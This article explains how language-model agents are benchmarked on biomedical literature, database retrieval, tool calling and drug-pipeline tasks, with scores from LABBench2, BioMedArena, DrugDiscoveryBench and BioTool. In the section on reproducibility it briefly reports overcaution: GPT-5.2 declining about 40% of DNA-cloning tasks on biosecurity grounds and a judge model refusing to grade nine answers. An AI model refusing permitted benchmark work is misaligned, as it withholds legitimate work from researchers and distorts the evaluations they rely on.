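# Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Biomedical Literature, Tool Selection and Drug-Pipeline Data

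## What a biomedical agent is asked to do, and how it is tested

A biomedical research agent is a system built around a large language model that works towards answering a question about biology or medicine by searching papers, querying databases and running code. Researchers try such agents on jobs like finding drug targets, analysing gene-activity data and extracting compounds from patents. Developers and outside groups test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks whose answers they already know. The early biomedical benchmarks, from 2013 onwards, mostly tested whether a program could find a document and read it. Many of those from 2025 and 2026 contain problems that an expert would solve in several steps, each depending on earlier ones, which makes the benchmarks closer to real research but a failing score harder to interpret.

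### The agent loop

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, reviewed 115 studies and used "agent" only for systems that run a loop of task, reasoning, action and feedback. They excluded systems that retrieve text once and then answer.

After a user states a goal, the language model inside the agent, called the backbone, chooses the next action. When it needs information, it writes a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it (a protein database and a gene symbol, say). The backbone usually cannot execute the call itself. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes how the model issues the instruction and a separate program, the harness, executes it and inserts the result into the text that the model reads next. The backbone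 then chooses another action, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer or runs out of time. The tool registry is the set of available tools and their descriptions. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the answer.

The harness also controls how much of the earlier work the model can see and what happens after a failed call. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats any test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together.

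In Anthropic's terms, a benchmark task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at the task, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. A biomedical benchmark also needs a list of permitted tools and an answer key, meaning the answers its makers treat as correct.

Scale Labs' *DrugDiscoveryBench* is a set of 82 tasks from the early stages of drug discovery. The agent receives a written question and works in a software environment with 226 biomedical functions, 76 data files and 117 scientific packages. It has 120 minutes and must write only its final answer to a file. A second language model then grades that file against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that domain experts wrote for the task. Scale Labs runs each agent three times and averages the results.

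### One task from start to finish

One of the 82 tasks concerns basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The agent must name the top-ranked protein drug target for the disease, a target being the molecule that a drug acts on. Four rules fix what "top-ranked" means:

- A clinical variant database must list at least one pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant of the gene for this disease, that is, a change in its DNA that causes the disease or probably does.
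- The protein must sit in the cell membrane or leave the cell as a secretion.
- The gene must not carry the label of tumour suppressor, a gene whose normal job is to hold cancer back.
- Among the survivors, the winner is the protein with the most isoforms (alternative versions from the same gene) in UniProt, a reference database of proteins. The number of pathogenic variants breaks ties.

The answer is the protein smoothened, whose gene symbol is SMO, and the agent must give both names.

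The agent starts with retrieval. The *basal cell carcinoma* page in Pharos, a drug-target database of the US National Institutes of Health, lists 393 targets associated with the disease, so the agent needs a complete candidate list and a program to filter it. It must also choose its tools, because isoform counts come from UniProt and disease-specific variants from a different kind of database. Its plan has to apply the filters before ranking the targets and specify the disease for every variant count. The agent also needs inference to decide from the records, for example, whether a protein that appears in several parts of the cell meets the location rule. Finally, it should check the selected target against all the rules again.

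A slip is possible at each of these points. The ones below are hypothetical, but they are ordinary mistakes for this kind of work.

| Where the slip occurs | What the agent does | What the answer file would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reads only the first page of candidate targets | Another gene if SMO was further down the list; the right answer, by luck, if it was not |
| Tool choice | Counts RNA transcripts in a genome database instead of isoforms in UniProt | The winner of a different ranking |
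| Planning | Never applies the tumour-suppressor rule | Possibly a tumour suppressor with a real link to the cancer |
| Inference | Treats variants of uncertain significance as likely pathogenic | Possibly a gene that the variant rule should have removed |
| Checking | Submits the winner without testing it against the rules | Any earlier error, uncorrected, or a gene symbol with no protein name |

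Of these errors, only the missing protein name would be visible in the file. With the others, the reader would see a well-formed gene symbol and the name of a real protein. *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?* (Siegel, 2026) describes this as the usual pattern on the longer tasks, where the agent loses track of part of the question and still submits a confident answer.

*Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?* (Akyürek, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from a very similar task, a question about a protein marker for melanoma, another skin cancer. Three agents had to rank skin-expressed genes by their number of pathogenic variants. All three correctly began with melanoma-associated entries, but at the last step they counted every pathogenic variant in each gene, whatever disease it caused. They returned genes such as BRCA2 and PTEN, which have large totals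 because of unrelated syndromes. The correct answer was CDKN2A, so all three scored zero.

Background knowledge offers some protection against a slip like that. SMO (smoothened) is a sensible answer for basal cell carcinoma. Krantz, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Dissection of Gαs and Hedgehog Signaling Cross-talk Reveals Therapeutic Opportunities to Target*, attribute the cancer to an overactive Hedgehog signalling pathway, which runs through smoothened. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug vismodegib, which blocks smoothened, for advanced forms of the cancer in 2012, according to Stanford Medicine's *skin tumors develop specific mutations to resist drug* (2015).

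But a backbone model that has learned about vismodegib in training could guess its target, SMO, without opening a database and still earn full marks. The rubrics include process criteria for whether the agent retrieved the right record or applied the stated filter, but Scale Labs leaves them out of the main score.

### The basic measures

Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly, and it means little without a baseline. In PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, a program that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 55.2%.

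DrugDiscoveryBench's stricter measure is pass rate, which counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every outcome criterion. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria would get 75 points under a partial-credit score but would fail under this measure. Refusals, timeouts and missing files also count as failures. An average over several runs can still hide inconsistency. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

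When the answer is a list, graders need two figures. Suppose the answer key contains 20 drugs and an agent returns 15, of which 12 are in the key. Its precision, the share of returned items that are correct, is 12/15, or 0.8. Its recall, the share of correct items that it returned, is 12/20, or 0.6. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.96 / 1.4 ≈ 0.69

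F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by returning everything. *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering* (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015) reports results from the first round of BioASQ, an annual contest in biomedical question answering. In one part of the contest, systems listed the biomedical concepts relevant to each question. A crude baseline that returned up to 100 concepts per question had a recall of 0.858 and a precision of 0.080. One entrant, which returned short lists, had a recall of 0.429 and a precision of 0.464. A plain average of recall and precision would put the baseline slightly ahead, at 0.469 against 0.447, but the entrant had the higher F1 averaged over the questions, at 0.366 against 0.123.

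The official ranking used another measure, mean average precision, which rewards correct items near the top of a list and barely penalises a long tail of wrong ones. The baseline led again on this measure, by 0.472 to 0.342, so which system looked better depended on the choice of measure.

### From question sets to multi-step tasks

The first BioASQ contest, in 2013, used 282 test questions from biomedical experts, and only three teams entered the question-answering task. The organisers split the task into two phases. In the first, systems searched for relevant articles and passages. In the second, the organisers gave them the correct articles and passages, and the systems wrote answers, so a poor search could not lower the answering score.

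In *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report 280 new questions and 45 teams, some of them using agentic systems. The contest now has an additional phase in which systems must answer before they receive the experts' material.

In *PubMedQA* (2019), Jin, Dhingra and colleagues removed the search step by giving systems the text they needed. They collected papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before heart surgery reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards, then cut the conclusion from each abstract and had systems infer the answer from the rest. Of the questions they sampled, 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. Their best model scored 68.1%, compared with 78.0% for a single human annotator. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a variant that leaves out the abstract, so the system has to find the evidence itself.

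Two benchmarks from 2024 came closer to testing what agents do. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave language models tools to query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as proteins and diseases. It tested two abilities separately, with 698 questions that the graph could answer and 1,385 scientific claims to verify against paper abstracts. A further 225 items combined these abilities by having the agent look up an entry in the graph and then check it against papers or up-to-date databases. For 96 of the 225, the correct verdict was that the graph was wrong. Existing agents could not do the combined task without adaptation, so Lin and colleagues built one that could attempt it.

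LAB-Bench, also from 2024, covered more of a biologist's work. Its eight categories included literature questions, figures, tables, databases, faulty laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning plans. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the original's compromises in *LABBench2*, the paper that introduces its successor. The questions were multiple-choice to make grading easy, and questions about a figure came with the figure, so models did not have to find it. Many tasks called for tools, but the models of the time had little access to search, which made the database questions some of the hardest. Models have since approached the maximum score or passed human scores in several categories.

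The next group of tests used longer tasks. BixBench (2025) has 205 open questions across 61 realistic data-analysis scenarios. Ahn reports accuracy of roughly 15% to 21% for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DrugDiscoveryBench, released in June 2026, has tasks that take an expert 3 to 12 steps, with an average of 6.3. The best agents at its release solved about half of the tasks.

### What a single score hides

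The length of a task also makes an overall score hard to interpret. Akyürek and colleagues describe a six-step task that starts from the proteins most strongly associated with Parkinson's disease, moves through a related gene and its published structures to a small molecule, and ends with a prediction of how the body breaks that molecule down. All three agents failed it. Gemini CLI picked the wrong partner gene at step two and continued with it to the end. Claude Code reached the compound database but applied a filter too early, which removed the small molecules it was looking for. Codex misread "small molecules" as the metal ions in the protein structure and predicted the metabolism of a zinc ion, a result odd enough that a chemist would have gone back to look for a mistake. A pass-rate table would show the same result for all three, although Gemini CLI needs to select evidence better, Claude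 Code needs to take more care with a query, and Codex needs to check its own results.

A rise in accuracy can overstate how much a model has improved at a task. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a retrieval system for life-science agents and tests it on LAB-Bench's DNA-sequence questions, where a model may decline to answer. With retrieval, overall accuracy rose from 52.5% to 63.8%, mostly because the model attempted more questions. The share it attempted rose from 85.0% to 98.8%, while the share of attempted questions it got right rose only from 61.8% to 64.6%.

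Lin and colleagues similarly argued that multiple-choice tests cannot show whether an agent understood the reasoning or had memorised a pattern. To address this, they tested abilities separately as well as together, as BioASQ did. This works, but separate tests cannot show whether an agent will retain a detail, such as the word "melanoma", over six steps.

Other benchmark makers grade more of the run. *LifeSciBench* uses rubrics that cover the reasoning and the use of evidence as well as the final answer. SciAgentArena's *A Living Benchmark for AI Agents in Science* sorts the errors of 18 agents on about 200 tasks into recurring types, such as calling the wrong software library or inspecting the data too little. These error types are more useful than a percentage score to someone repairing an agent, but identifying them depends on somebody reading the trajectories.

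### Two meanings of "drug-pipeline data"

Some of these tests concern drug-pipeline data, a phrase with two meanings that call for different skills.

A biomedical agent may be asked to search drug-pipeline data, which are records of the drugs in development. They give each drug asset's name (an asset is a specific candidate or programme), owner, target, disease and stage of development. A typical request would be to list every smoothened inhibitor now in clinical trials. The list can be scored by precision and recall. Much of the difficulty is in finding obscure entries and recognising when a laboratory code in one record and a generic name in another refer to the same compound.

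Drug-pipeline data can also mean the experimental and trial data from a drug programme, such as how strongly a compound binds its target, how quickly the liver clears it or how many patients responded. The agent is usually given these data and must draw a conclusion from them, such as whether a compound deserves further work. *TxBench-PP* (2026) tests this kind of judgement on small-molecule drugs before human trials. Many of its tasks are designed to penalise memorised solutions, so that an agent has to base its decision on the supplied measurements.

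## Finding and reading the evidence

An agent must find the right document and read the right part of it before it can list drugs or judge a compound. LABBench2, which Edison Scientific released in February 2026, has 1,912 tasks, and 1,373 of them depend on a paper, patent, trial record, supplementary file or database. The other 539 concern laboratory protocols and DNA. By early 2026 the best models could usually find a paper and answer a question from its text, but they did much worse when the answer was in a figure, a supplementary file or a database record.

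### Questions that only one source can answer

Laurent and colleagues hired biologists who held a PhD or were working towards one to write the literature questions. Each writer started from a paper, figure or table and had to ask a question that no other source would answer. Other parts of the same document counted as other sources, so a question about a figure was unacceptable if the main text gave the answer. The answer also could not be contradicted by any other source.

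For a hypothetical paper that tests a compound in mice at three doses, "Does the compound slow tumour growth?" would be a poor question, because the abstract answers it and a review article might too. A better question would be "What share of mice on the middle dose lost more than a tenth of their body weight?", because the answer may appear in only one table. The question must also name the compound and the type of mouse, or nobody could tell which paper it refers to.

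Other hired experts and Edison's own biologists then reviewed the questions over several rounds. They checked that the answer was correct and appeared in the source and nowhere else. For questions where the agent gets no document, they also checked that the wording was enough to identify the right document. Reviewers can't read every paper, so they could confirm only that they had found no other source.

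Writing questions automatically is cheaper but loses most of this control. *BioMedSearch* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick a topic, gather papers, summarise them and write 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries. On the easiest of three levels, models averaged 59.1% without the BioMedSearch retrieval system and 91.9% with it. The answer to a question written from a summary of several papers may appear in many places, so a correct reply doesn't show that the system found any particular document.

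An agent can get a well-written question wrong because it has no access to the paper. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, addressed this when it reused LitQA2, the literature questions from the original LAB-Bench. It had every system search the same index of papers and identified a subset of questions whose source papers have open full text in that index, so a paywall can't be the reason for a wrong answer on that subset.

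### What the agent has to find

The table gives the best score on each subset from Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, which compares models from late 2025 and early 2026. In every row except the last, the agent receives only a question and must find the source itself.

| Subset | Where the answer is | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | The full text of a research paper | 168 | 85.1% |
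| PatentQA | A patent | 121 | 90.9% |
| TrialQA | A clinical trial record | 120 | 93.3% |
| TableQA2 | A table in a paper | 100 | 70.0% |
| DbQA2 | A record in a biological database | 86 | 45.3% |
| FigQA2 | A figure in a paper | 101 | 42.6% |
| SuppQA2 | A paper's supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% |
| SourceQuality | A panel's reason for rejecting a named study | 150 | 90.0% |

LitQA3 is the direct successor to LitQA2. Most of its questions are new, but some are old ones reworded to work without answer options. PatentQA and TrialQA take the same approach to patents and trial records, which matter more to drug developers, and some of their questions require reading a figure or table in the document.

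The best score on SuppQA2 is less than half the best score on LitQA3, even though an agent could find the paper that the supplementary files belong to in the same way. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the file formats cause the difference. Supplementary material may come as PDFs, spreadsheets, plain data files or images, and an agent that can read a web page may be unable to open a spreadsheet or may look in the wrong sheet.

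For DbQA2, the team used a language model to analyse where 1,000 recent biology preprints got or deposited their data. Biologists then edited the resulting ranking of databases and added sources of their own. The final list had 43 databases, with an average of two questions each. The questions ask for obscure details so that a model can't answer from memory. This seems to have worked, as GPT-5.2 without tools got only 7.0% right in Laurent and colleagues' tests. An agent with tools still has to learn how each database arranges its records and tell apart entries with similar names.

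### Separating reading from retrieval

A wrong answer about a figure could mean that the agent never found the paper or that it misread the figure. LABBench2 separates these two causes by asking each figure and table question in three versions. In the first, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In the second, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and must find the right figure or table. In the third, it receives only the question.

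GPT-5.2 had the top score on all three versions of the figure task. It answered 67 of 101 questions correctly when given the image, 65 when given the PDF and 43 when it had to find the paper. Having to find the figure within the PDF made almost no difference, and a gap of two questions is well within chance. Having to find the paper as well lowered its score by another 22 questions. The largest loss was the 34 questions it missed even when given the image.

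If GPT-5.2 reads a figure equally well however it reaches it, 43 correct answers out of a possible 65 would mean that it reached the right figure about two-thirds of the time. With tools, it scored 81.5% on LitQA3, where it also had to find the paper but answered from the text. The two sets use different papers, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the agent often finds the right paper but fails to retrieve the figure, for example because its search tool returns text without images. Laurent and colleagues likewise report that models with web search have become better at retrieving papers but still struggle to access the information inside them. Scores fell most when a model had to identify the right source and then locate a particular figure, table or supplementary item in it.

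Tables are easier, with top scores of 95.0% when the model was given the image, 88.0% when it was given the PDF and 70.0% when it had to find the source. Each score came from a different model, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but nearly all of the difficulty with tables comes from finding them.

SeqQA2, the benchmark's set of DNA and protein sequence tasks, uses the same design, with 20 examples of each of 20 question types. The sequence may be in the question or in a file, or the model may have to fetch it. Many questions have several valid answers, so a program checks each answer, for instance by simulating the copying reaction that a proposed pair of DNA primers would start. Models did about equally well whether the sequence was in the question or in a file, but very badly when they had to fetch it, even with tools. A biologist would therefore get much better help by pasting in the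 right sequence than by giving only the gene's name.

The two remaining subsets depend less on retrieval. ProtocolQA2 contains 125 laboratory protocols in which an expert has planted an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and the model must identify the error that explains a failed experiment. The best model scored 61.6%. In CloningQA, the model must write 14 complete plans for assembling pieces of DNA, and the best model got five right.

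### Results with and without tools

On the kinds of task that both benchmarks cover, models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the original. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the open-response format and to the need to find sources or work with files.

Some of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. A model that knows half the answers and guesses among four options for the rest would score 62.5% on a multiple-choice test but 50% on an open one. That 12.5-point difference is less than half of the 26-point drop, so the tasks must be harder too. The new benchmark changed the questions, the format and the setting together, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

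Web search and code execution made a large difference. The leaderboard averages the 15 parts of the benchmark, counting the three versions of the figure and table tasks separately.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% |

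Gemini 3 Pro was the best model without tools but only third with them, so a ranking based on scores without tools can mislead someone choosing a research agent. The gains are not all due to tools, because the runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting. Each of those runs also lacks a score for one of the 15 parts, and the average gives the 14 cloning tasks the same weight as the 400 sequence questions.

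Laurent and colleagues report that tools helped most on LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA. This is to be expected, because each question in these subsets depends on a single document. Tools helped less on SuppQA2, where scores stayed far below those for questions about main text, and DbQA2 remained one of the hardest subsets.

These results seem to be reproducible. In June 2026 Generality Labs, which maintains a separate version of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark, reran GPT-5.2 on several parts of it. The model scored 79.9% on LitQA3 with tools, compared with 81.5% originally, and 5.8% on DbQA2 without tools, compared with 7.0%. The 79.9% figure leaves out nine answers that the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade. If those counted as wrong, the score would be 75.6%. GPT-5.2 also declined about 40% of the cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds, so its low score there is partly due to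 these refusals.

### BioMedArena's high scores without tools

A second group got nearly the opposite pattern from the same questions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used *BioMedArena*, their open-source toolkit for comparing agents under shared conditions, to test models on the 821 LABBench2 questions in seven subsets, using only text. They compared each model's results without tools to its results in their own harness, and averaged the results for two Gemini and four Claude models.

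| Subsets | Without tools | Gain with tools and harness |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA3, PatentQA, TrialQA | 75% to 93% | 0.7 to 9.4 points |
| SuppQA2 | 10% to 25% | 38.1 points |
| DbQA2 | 10% to 25% | 41.9 points |
| TableQA2 | 10% to 25% | 52.0 points |
| FigQA2 | About 13% | 12.9 points |

The large gains in the middle of the table make sense, because a model can't consult a database or open a supplementary file without tools. The gain on FigQA2 is small because the tools in this set-up mostly handle text. The scores in the top row are puzzling, because models with no access to any document answered at least three-quarters of the questions, even though reviewers had checked that each question needed one particular document.

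Laurent and colleagues' results make such scores hard to believe. Both groups tested Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 34.9% without tools across the 15 parts of LABBench2. If it had scored 75% on LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA, its average on the other 12 parts would have been about 25%. Four of those 12 give the model the figure or table, and their top scores range from 64% to 95%. If Opus 4.6 had scored just 60% on those four, its average on the remaining eight, which include SourceQuality and the protocol questions, would have been about 7%. So it almost certainly scored far below 75% on the three literature subsets in Edison's tests.

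The models may have memorised the sources, but two results count against this explanation. Papers, patents and trial records are all plausible training material, and some of the LitQA3 questions are adapted from an older public set. However, Opus 4.6 would have memorised the same material when Edison tested it. If models were recalling obscure details, the stronger ones should also have had a much bigger lead. Across all 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested, overall accuracy without tools on the seven subsets ranged only from 42.5% to 52.1%, while the same models ranged from 10.7% to 43.0% on HLE-Gold, a set of 149 very hard biology and chemistry questions. The lowest score on the seven subsets came from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Even if it got a quarter of the table, figure, database and supplementary questions right, it must have answered about 60% of the literature, patent and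 trial questions correctly.

The answers might instead be easy to guess. LABBench2 has no answer options, but some open questions, such as whether a protein's level rose or fell, still have few plausible answers. Guessing may raise scores in both tests, but it can't explain why they were so much higher in one than in the other, since both used the same questions.

Lenient grading could explain a difference between the tests, but probably not one this large. In BioMedArena, an LLM judge is the main grader for open answers. For answers with a fixed form, such as a number, a simple rule grades first, and the judge reviews only those the rule marked wrong. This review is meant to accept answers like "0.55" when the key has "0.545", but it can only raise a score. A judge would have to accept a great many wrong answers to produce scores of 75% to 93%, and the same lenience should have raised scores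 on SuppQA2, which stayed below 25%.

The remaining possibility is that the models saw different material. BioMedArena converts each benchmark automatically by matching the names of its data fields, and its common format has a place for context that comes with a question. If a passage from the source paper ended up in the prompt, scores would rise much more on questions about text than on those about tables, databases and supplementary files. That would fit the results better than the other explanations, but it is speculation. Wu and colleagues have released a record of each task, so reading the prompts from the runs without tools should show whether this happened.

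Until somebody does, the small gains on the literature subsets are poor evidence that agents can do without search. The gains on supplementary files, databases and tables are more believable because the starting scores are low, as they should be. With tools and the harness, the models averaged between 50% and 65% on these three subsets. The averages on SuppQA2 and DbQA2 are higher than the scores of the best single model on Edison's leaderboard. Better tools may be the reason, although the difference in grading could have contributed.

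### Scores from late 2026

Reported totals for newer models are much higher. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) transcribes a comparison table that Google published when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. In the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 86.2% on LABBench2, Claude Opus 5 scores 84.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each score 82.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 81.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 80.1%.

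This score may not be comparable with GPT-5.2's 60.9%, which is 25 points lower and about half a year older. Google's table does not give the subsets, the tools or the number of runs, and these can matter more than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% on Edison's leaderboard and 82.3% in BioMedArena, which left out the sequence, cloning and protocol tasks, among others. If Google used a similar selection, most of the 25-point gain would disappear.

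Some of the real progress may come from agents searching again when their first search fails. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes the model's gains to extra reasoning steps and repeated tool calls on complex tasks. LABBench2 may also have become a weaker test, because the model could have seen it in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, a month after the benchmark became public.

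Google's table can't show whether agents have improved at the things they were worst at, such as handling supplementary files and figures. Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances* page hosts the leaderboard with separate scores for each subset and lists its last LABBench2 update as March 2026.

### Judging whether a study is good evidence

An agent may find the right paper and read it correctly but still be wrong to rely on it. For example, a study with no comparison group may be of little use for judging whether a drug prevents strokes, even if its title looks relevant. SourceQuality tests whether a model can recognise this kind of problem.

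LABBench2 bases 150 questions on 100 open-access systematic reviews, which collect the research on a narrow question and decide by stated rules what to include. The reviews list the studies that their expert panels rejected and give reasons. Each LABBench2 question names a rejected study and the review's research question, states that a panel found the study unsuitable, and asks why. Edison's staff checked that an expert could work out the answer from the research question and the study's design.

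Laurent and colleagues chose not to give the model a checklist because real studies go wrong in ways that no list would cover, and because a model could go through a list mechanically without identifying which flaw matters. A good answer may depend on relevance (for example, the study enrolled the wrong kind of patient) or on method, and the model has to identify which was decisive.

Gemini 3 Pro has the best SourceQuality score, 90.0%, which is about as high as the top scores for finding patents and trials. In this test, the model is told that a study is unsuitable and only has to explain why, so the score doesn't measure how often it can pick out bad evidence. An agent at work has to notice the problem unprompted, and one that accepted every study it found could still do well on SourceQuality. Answers are also graded against the panel's stated reason. When a study has several faults, as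 many weak studies do, a model that names a real but different one may lose the mark.

An agent with web search could also look up the panel's reason instead of assessing the study, because the reviews are open access. SciConBench, a Princeton University benchmark in which agents draw conclusions from published research, blocks the pages that contain the expert answer. It reports low scores for factual accuracy under those conditions.

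SourceQuality could do the same, and it could test the agent's decision as well as its explanation. Because the reviews also record which studies the panels accepted, SourceQuality could give an agent an unlabeled mix of accepted and rejected studies and have it decide which to trust.

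## Choosing a tool and calling it correctly

Low scores on DbQA2, the database questions in LABBench2, could come from choosing a poor database, using a wrong identifier or misreading a record. Other benchmarks examine the tool call itself. Their results suggest that a call that fails to run is easier to fix than a valid call for the wrong data, because only the failed call gives the agent an error message.

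### Four decisions in one call

Suppose a user asks which drugs in clinical trials block Topo-I, an enzyme that untwists DNA and a common target of cancer drugs. The agent first has to decide whether it needs a tool. Its backbone model may be able to name irinotecan and topotecan, two long-established drugs, but can't confirm without a tool that the list is complete. The agent must then pick the right tool, and the registry may have both one that takes a target and returns drugs and one that takes a drug and returns targets.

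Next, the agent must fill in the arguments. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, lists the enzyme under the identifier CHEMBL1781, so a call that passes "Topo-I" may find nothing. Finally, the agent must read the result correctly. *BIORESEARCHER* (Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for drug-development questions with a tool of this kind, which returned 24 drugs for Topo-I. The tool covers only drugs that have reached phase 2, the middle stage of human trials, so an agent that presented the 24 as every drug in trials would leave out those still in phase 1.

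### The many names of topoisomerase I

Entity resolution means deciding that different names or identifiers refer to the same gene, disease or drug. Kinas and colleagues show why this is hard with the example of Topo-I, which researchers also call "topo1", "topoisomerase I" and "TOP1", the gene symbol. The genome database Ensembl lists it as ENSG00000198900. An agent that searches one source for "topoisomerase I" and another for "TOP1" may not recognise that both sets of results concern the same protein. It might then report weak evidence for two targets instead of strong evidence for one, or take an empty result to mean that no drug exists.

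It could also treat separate genes as the same one. Humans have another gene, TOP1MT, for a mitochondrial version of the enzyme, and a loose text search could return that gene's record instead.

Disease names cause similar trouble. Non-small-cell lung cancer has a single identifier in one widely used catalogue of diseases, but The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour data, has separate codes for two of the cancer's main types. An agent that uses only one of those codes misses the patients with the other type. Links between drugs and targets are also unreliable. Trastuzumab deruxtecan, one of the 24 drugs, is an antibody that carries a Topo-I blocker, but the antibody binds another protein, HER2. A database could reasonably list the drug under either target.

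BioResearcher, the agent that Kinas and colleagues built, converts each gene, disease and drug name into a standard identifier before it starts the research. One component does this with eight lookup tools, and the rest of the system works from the resulting table. This prevents mismatches between sources, although one wrong identifier in the table would misdirect every later search that uses it.

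### How BioTool's questions were made

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BioTool*, tested whether a model can turn a question into a correct call. They selected 34 tools from Ensembl, UniProt and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Together these tools have 124 endpoints, each a specific function with its own arguments. The team worked backwards from calls to questions:

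1. They chose arguments with biological meaning, such as gene symbols, and ran randomly sampled combinations of them.
2. They discarded calls that failed, timed out or returned nothing, along with near-duplicates and results of little biological interest.
3. OpenAI's o3 read each remaining call with its result and wrote questions that a researcher might ask, without naming the tool. Its instructions asked for one broad question and one specific question per call.
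4. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected pairs in which the result did not help to answer the question. One relevant fact was enough to keep a pair.
5. People with at least college-level training in bioinformatics removed poor questions and corrected the wording of the rest.

This left 7,040 question-call pairs, of which 1,408 formed the test set. Working backwards ensures that every reference call runs, but not that it is the best or only way to answer its question.

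BioTool's three metrics compare what the calls return. For question *i*, let *oᵢ* be the text that the reference call returns and *ôᵢ* the text that the model's call returns. An embedding model called MedCPT converts each text into a list of numbers, and Sim measures how alike the two lists are. A call that fails gets a similarity of 0. Over *n* questions:

- BioTool score = (1/*n*) × Σ Sim(*ôᵢ*, *oᵢ*)
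- API success = (1/*n*) × the number of questions where Sim(*ôᵢ*, *oᵢ*) > 0
- Exact match = (1/*n*) × the number of questions where Sim(*ôᵢ*, *oᵢ*) = 1

The paper prints the first formula without dividing by *n*, but the scores it reports are clearly averages, here multiplied by 100.

### A small trained model against large untrained ones

Gao and colleagues gave the commercial models instructions in the prompt and fine-tuned several small open models by training them further on the other 5,632 pairs. The best was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

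| Model | NCBI score | UniProt score | Ensembl score | Overall score | API success | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 97.8% | 42.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 89.4% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 86.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 53.4 | 71.9 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 73.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.5 | 78.7 | 72.8 | 55.4 | 64.4% | 3.5% |

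GPT-5.1 scored 15.5 on NCBI, but the other metrics suggest a narrower problem than ignorance of the database. Only 16.6% of its NCBI calls succeeded. Dividing the score by the success rate gives an average similarity of about 0.93 for the successful calls, the same as Claude's. Across all three databases, GPT-5.1 failed on 35.6% of questions, and almost all of these failures (34.9% of the test set) included an argument absent from the reference call. This looks like a repeated formatting error, which a clearer prompt or showing the model the error message might fix.

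One of Claude's failures had a different cause, the format of a species name. The question asked which genetic variants in a stretch of DNA tend to be inherited together in a goat population. Claude passed "goat" as the species, and Ensembl rejected the call because it requires "capra_hircus". The fine-tuned model had learned this convention and got an answer. In normal use, an agent could read the error, look up the Latin name and try again, but BioTool scores only the first attempt.

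The fine-tuned model's lead also depends on how the data were split. There are more pairs than unique calls, so some calls must have two questions. (The paper gives the number of unique calls as 6,391 in one place and 3,829 in another.) A random split can put one question in the training set and the other in the test set. Gao and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which no endpoint in the test set appeared in training. The fine-tuned model scored 84.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.1, scored 83.5. On the random split, Codex scored 56.3. Most of the fine-tuned model's lead therefore came from practice with particular endpoints, which is useful to a laboratory with a fixed set of tools but much less useful to one that keeps adding them.

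### What embedding similarity can wrongly reward

An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, but a biologist may need one exact value from it. Records for the same gene in humans and mice have nearly the same fields and much of the same wording, so a call that leaves out the species could return the wrong organism's record and still get a high similarity score. Any similarity above zero counts as an API success. On UniProt, 97.9% of GPT-5.1's calls succeeded and their average similarity was about 0.8, but only 1.7% of its results matched the reference exactly. These figures can't show how many of the other results contained the fact the user wanted.

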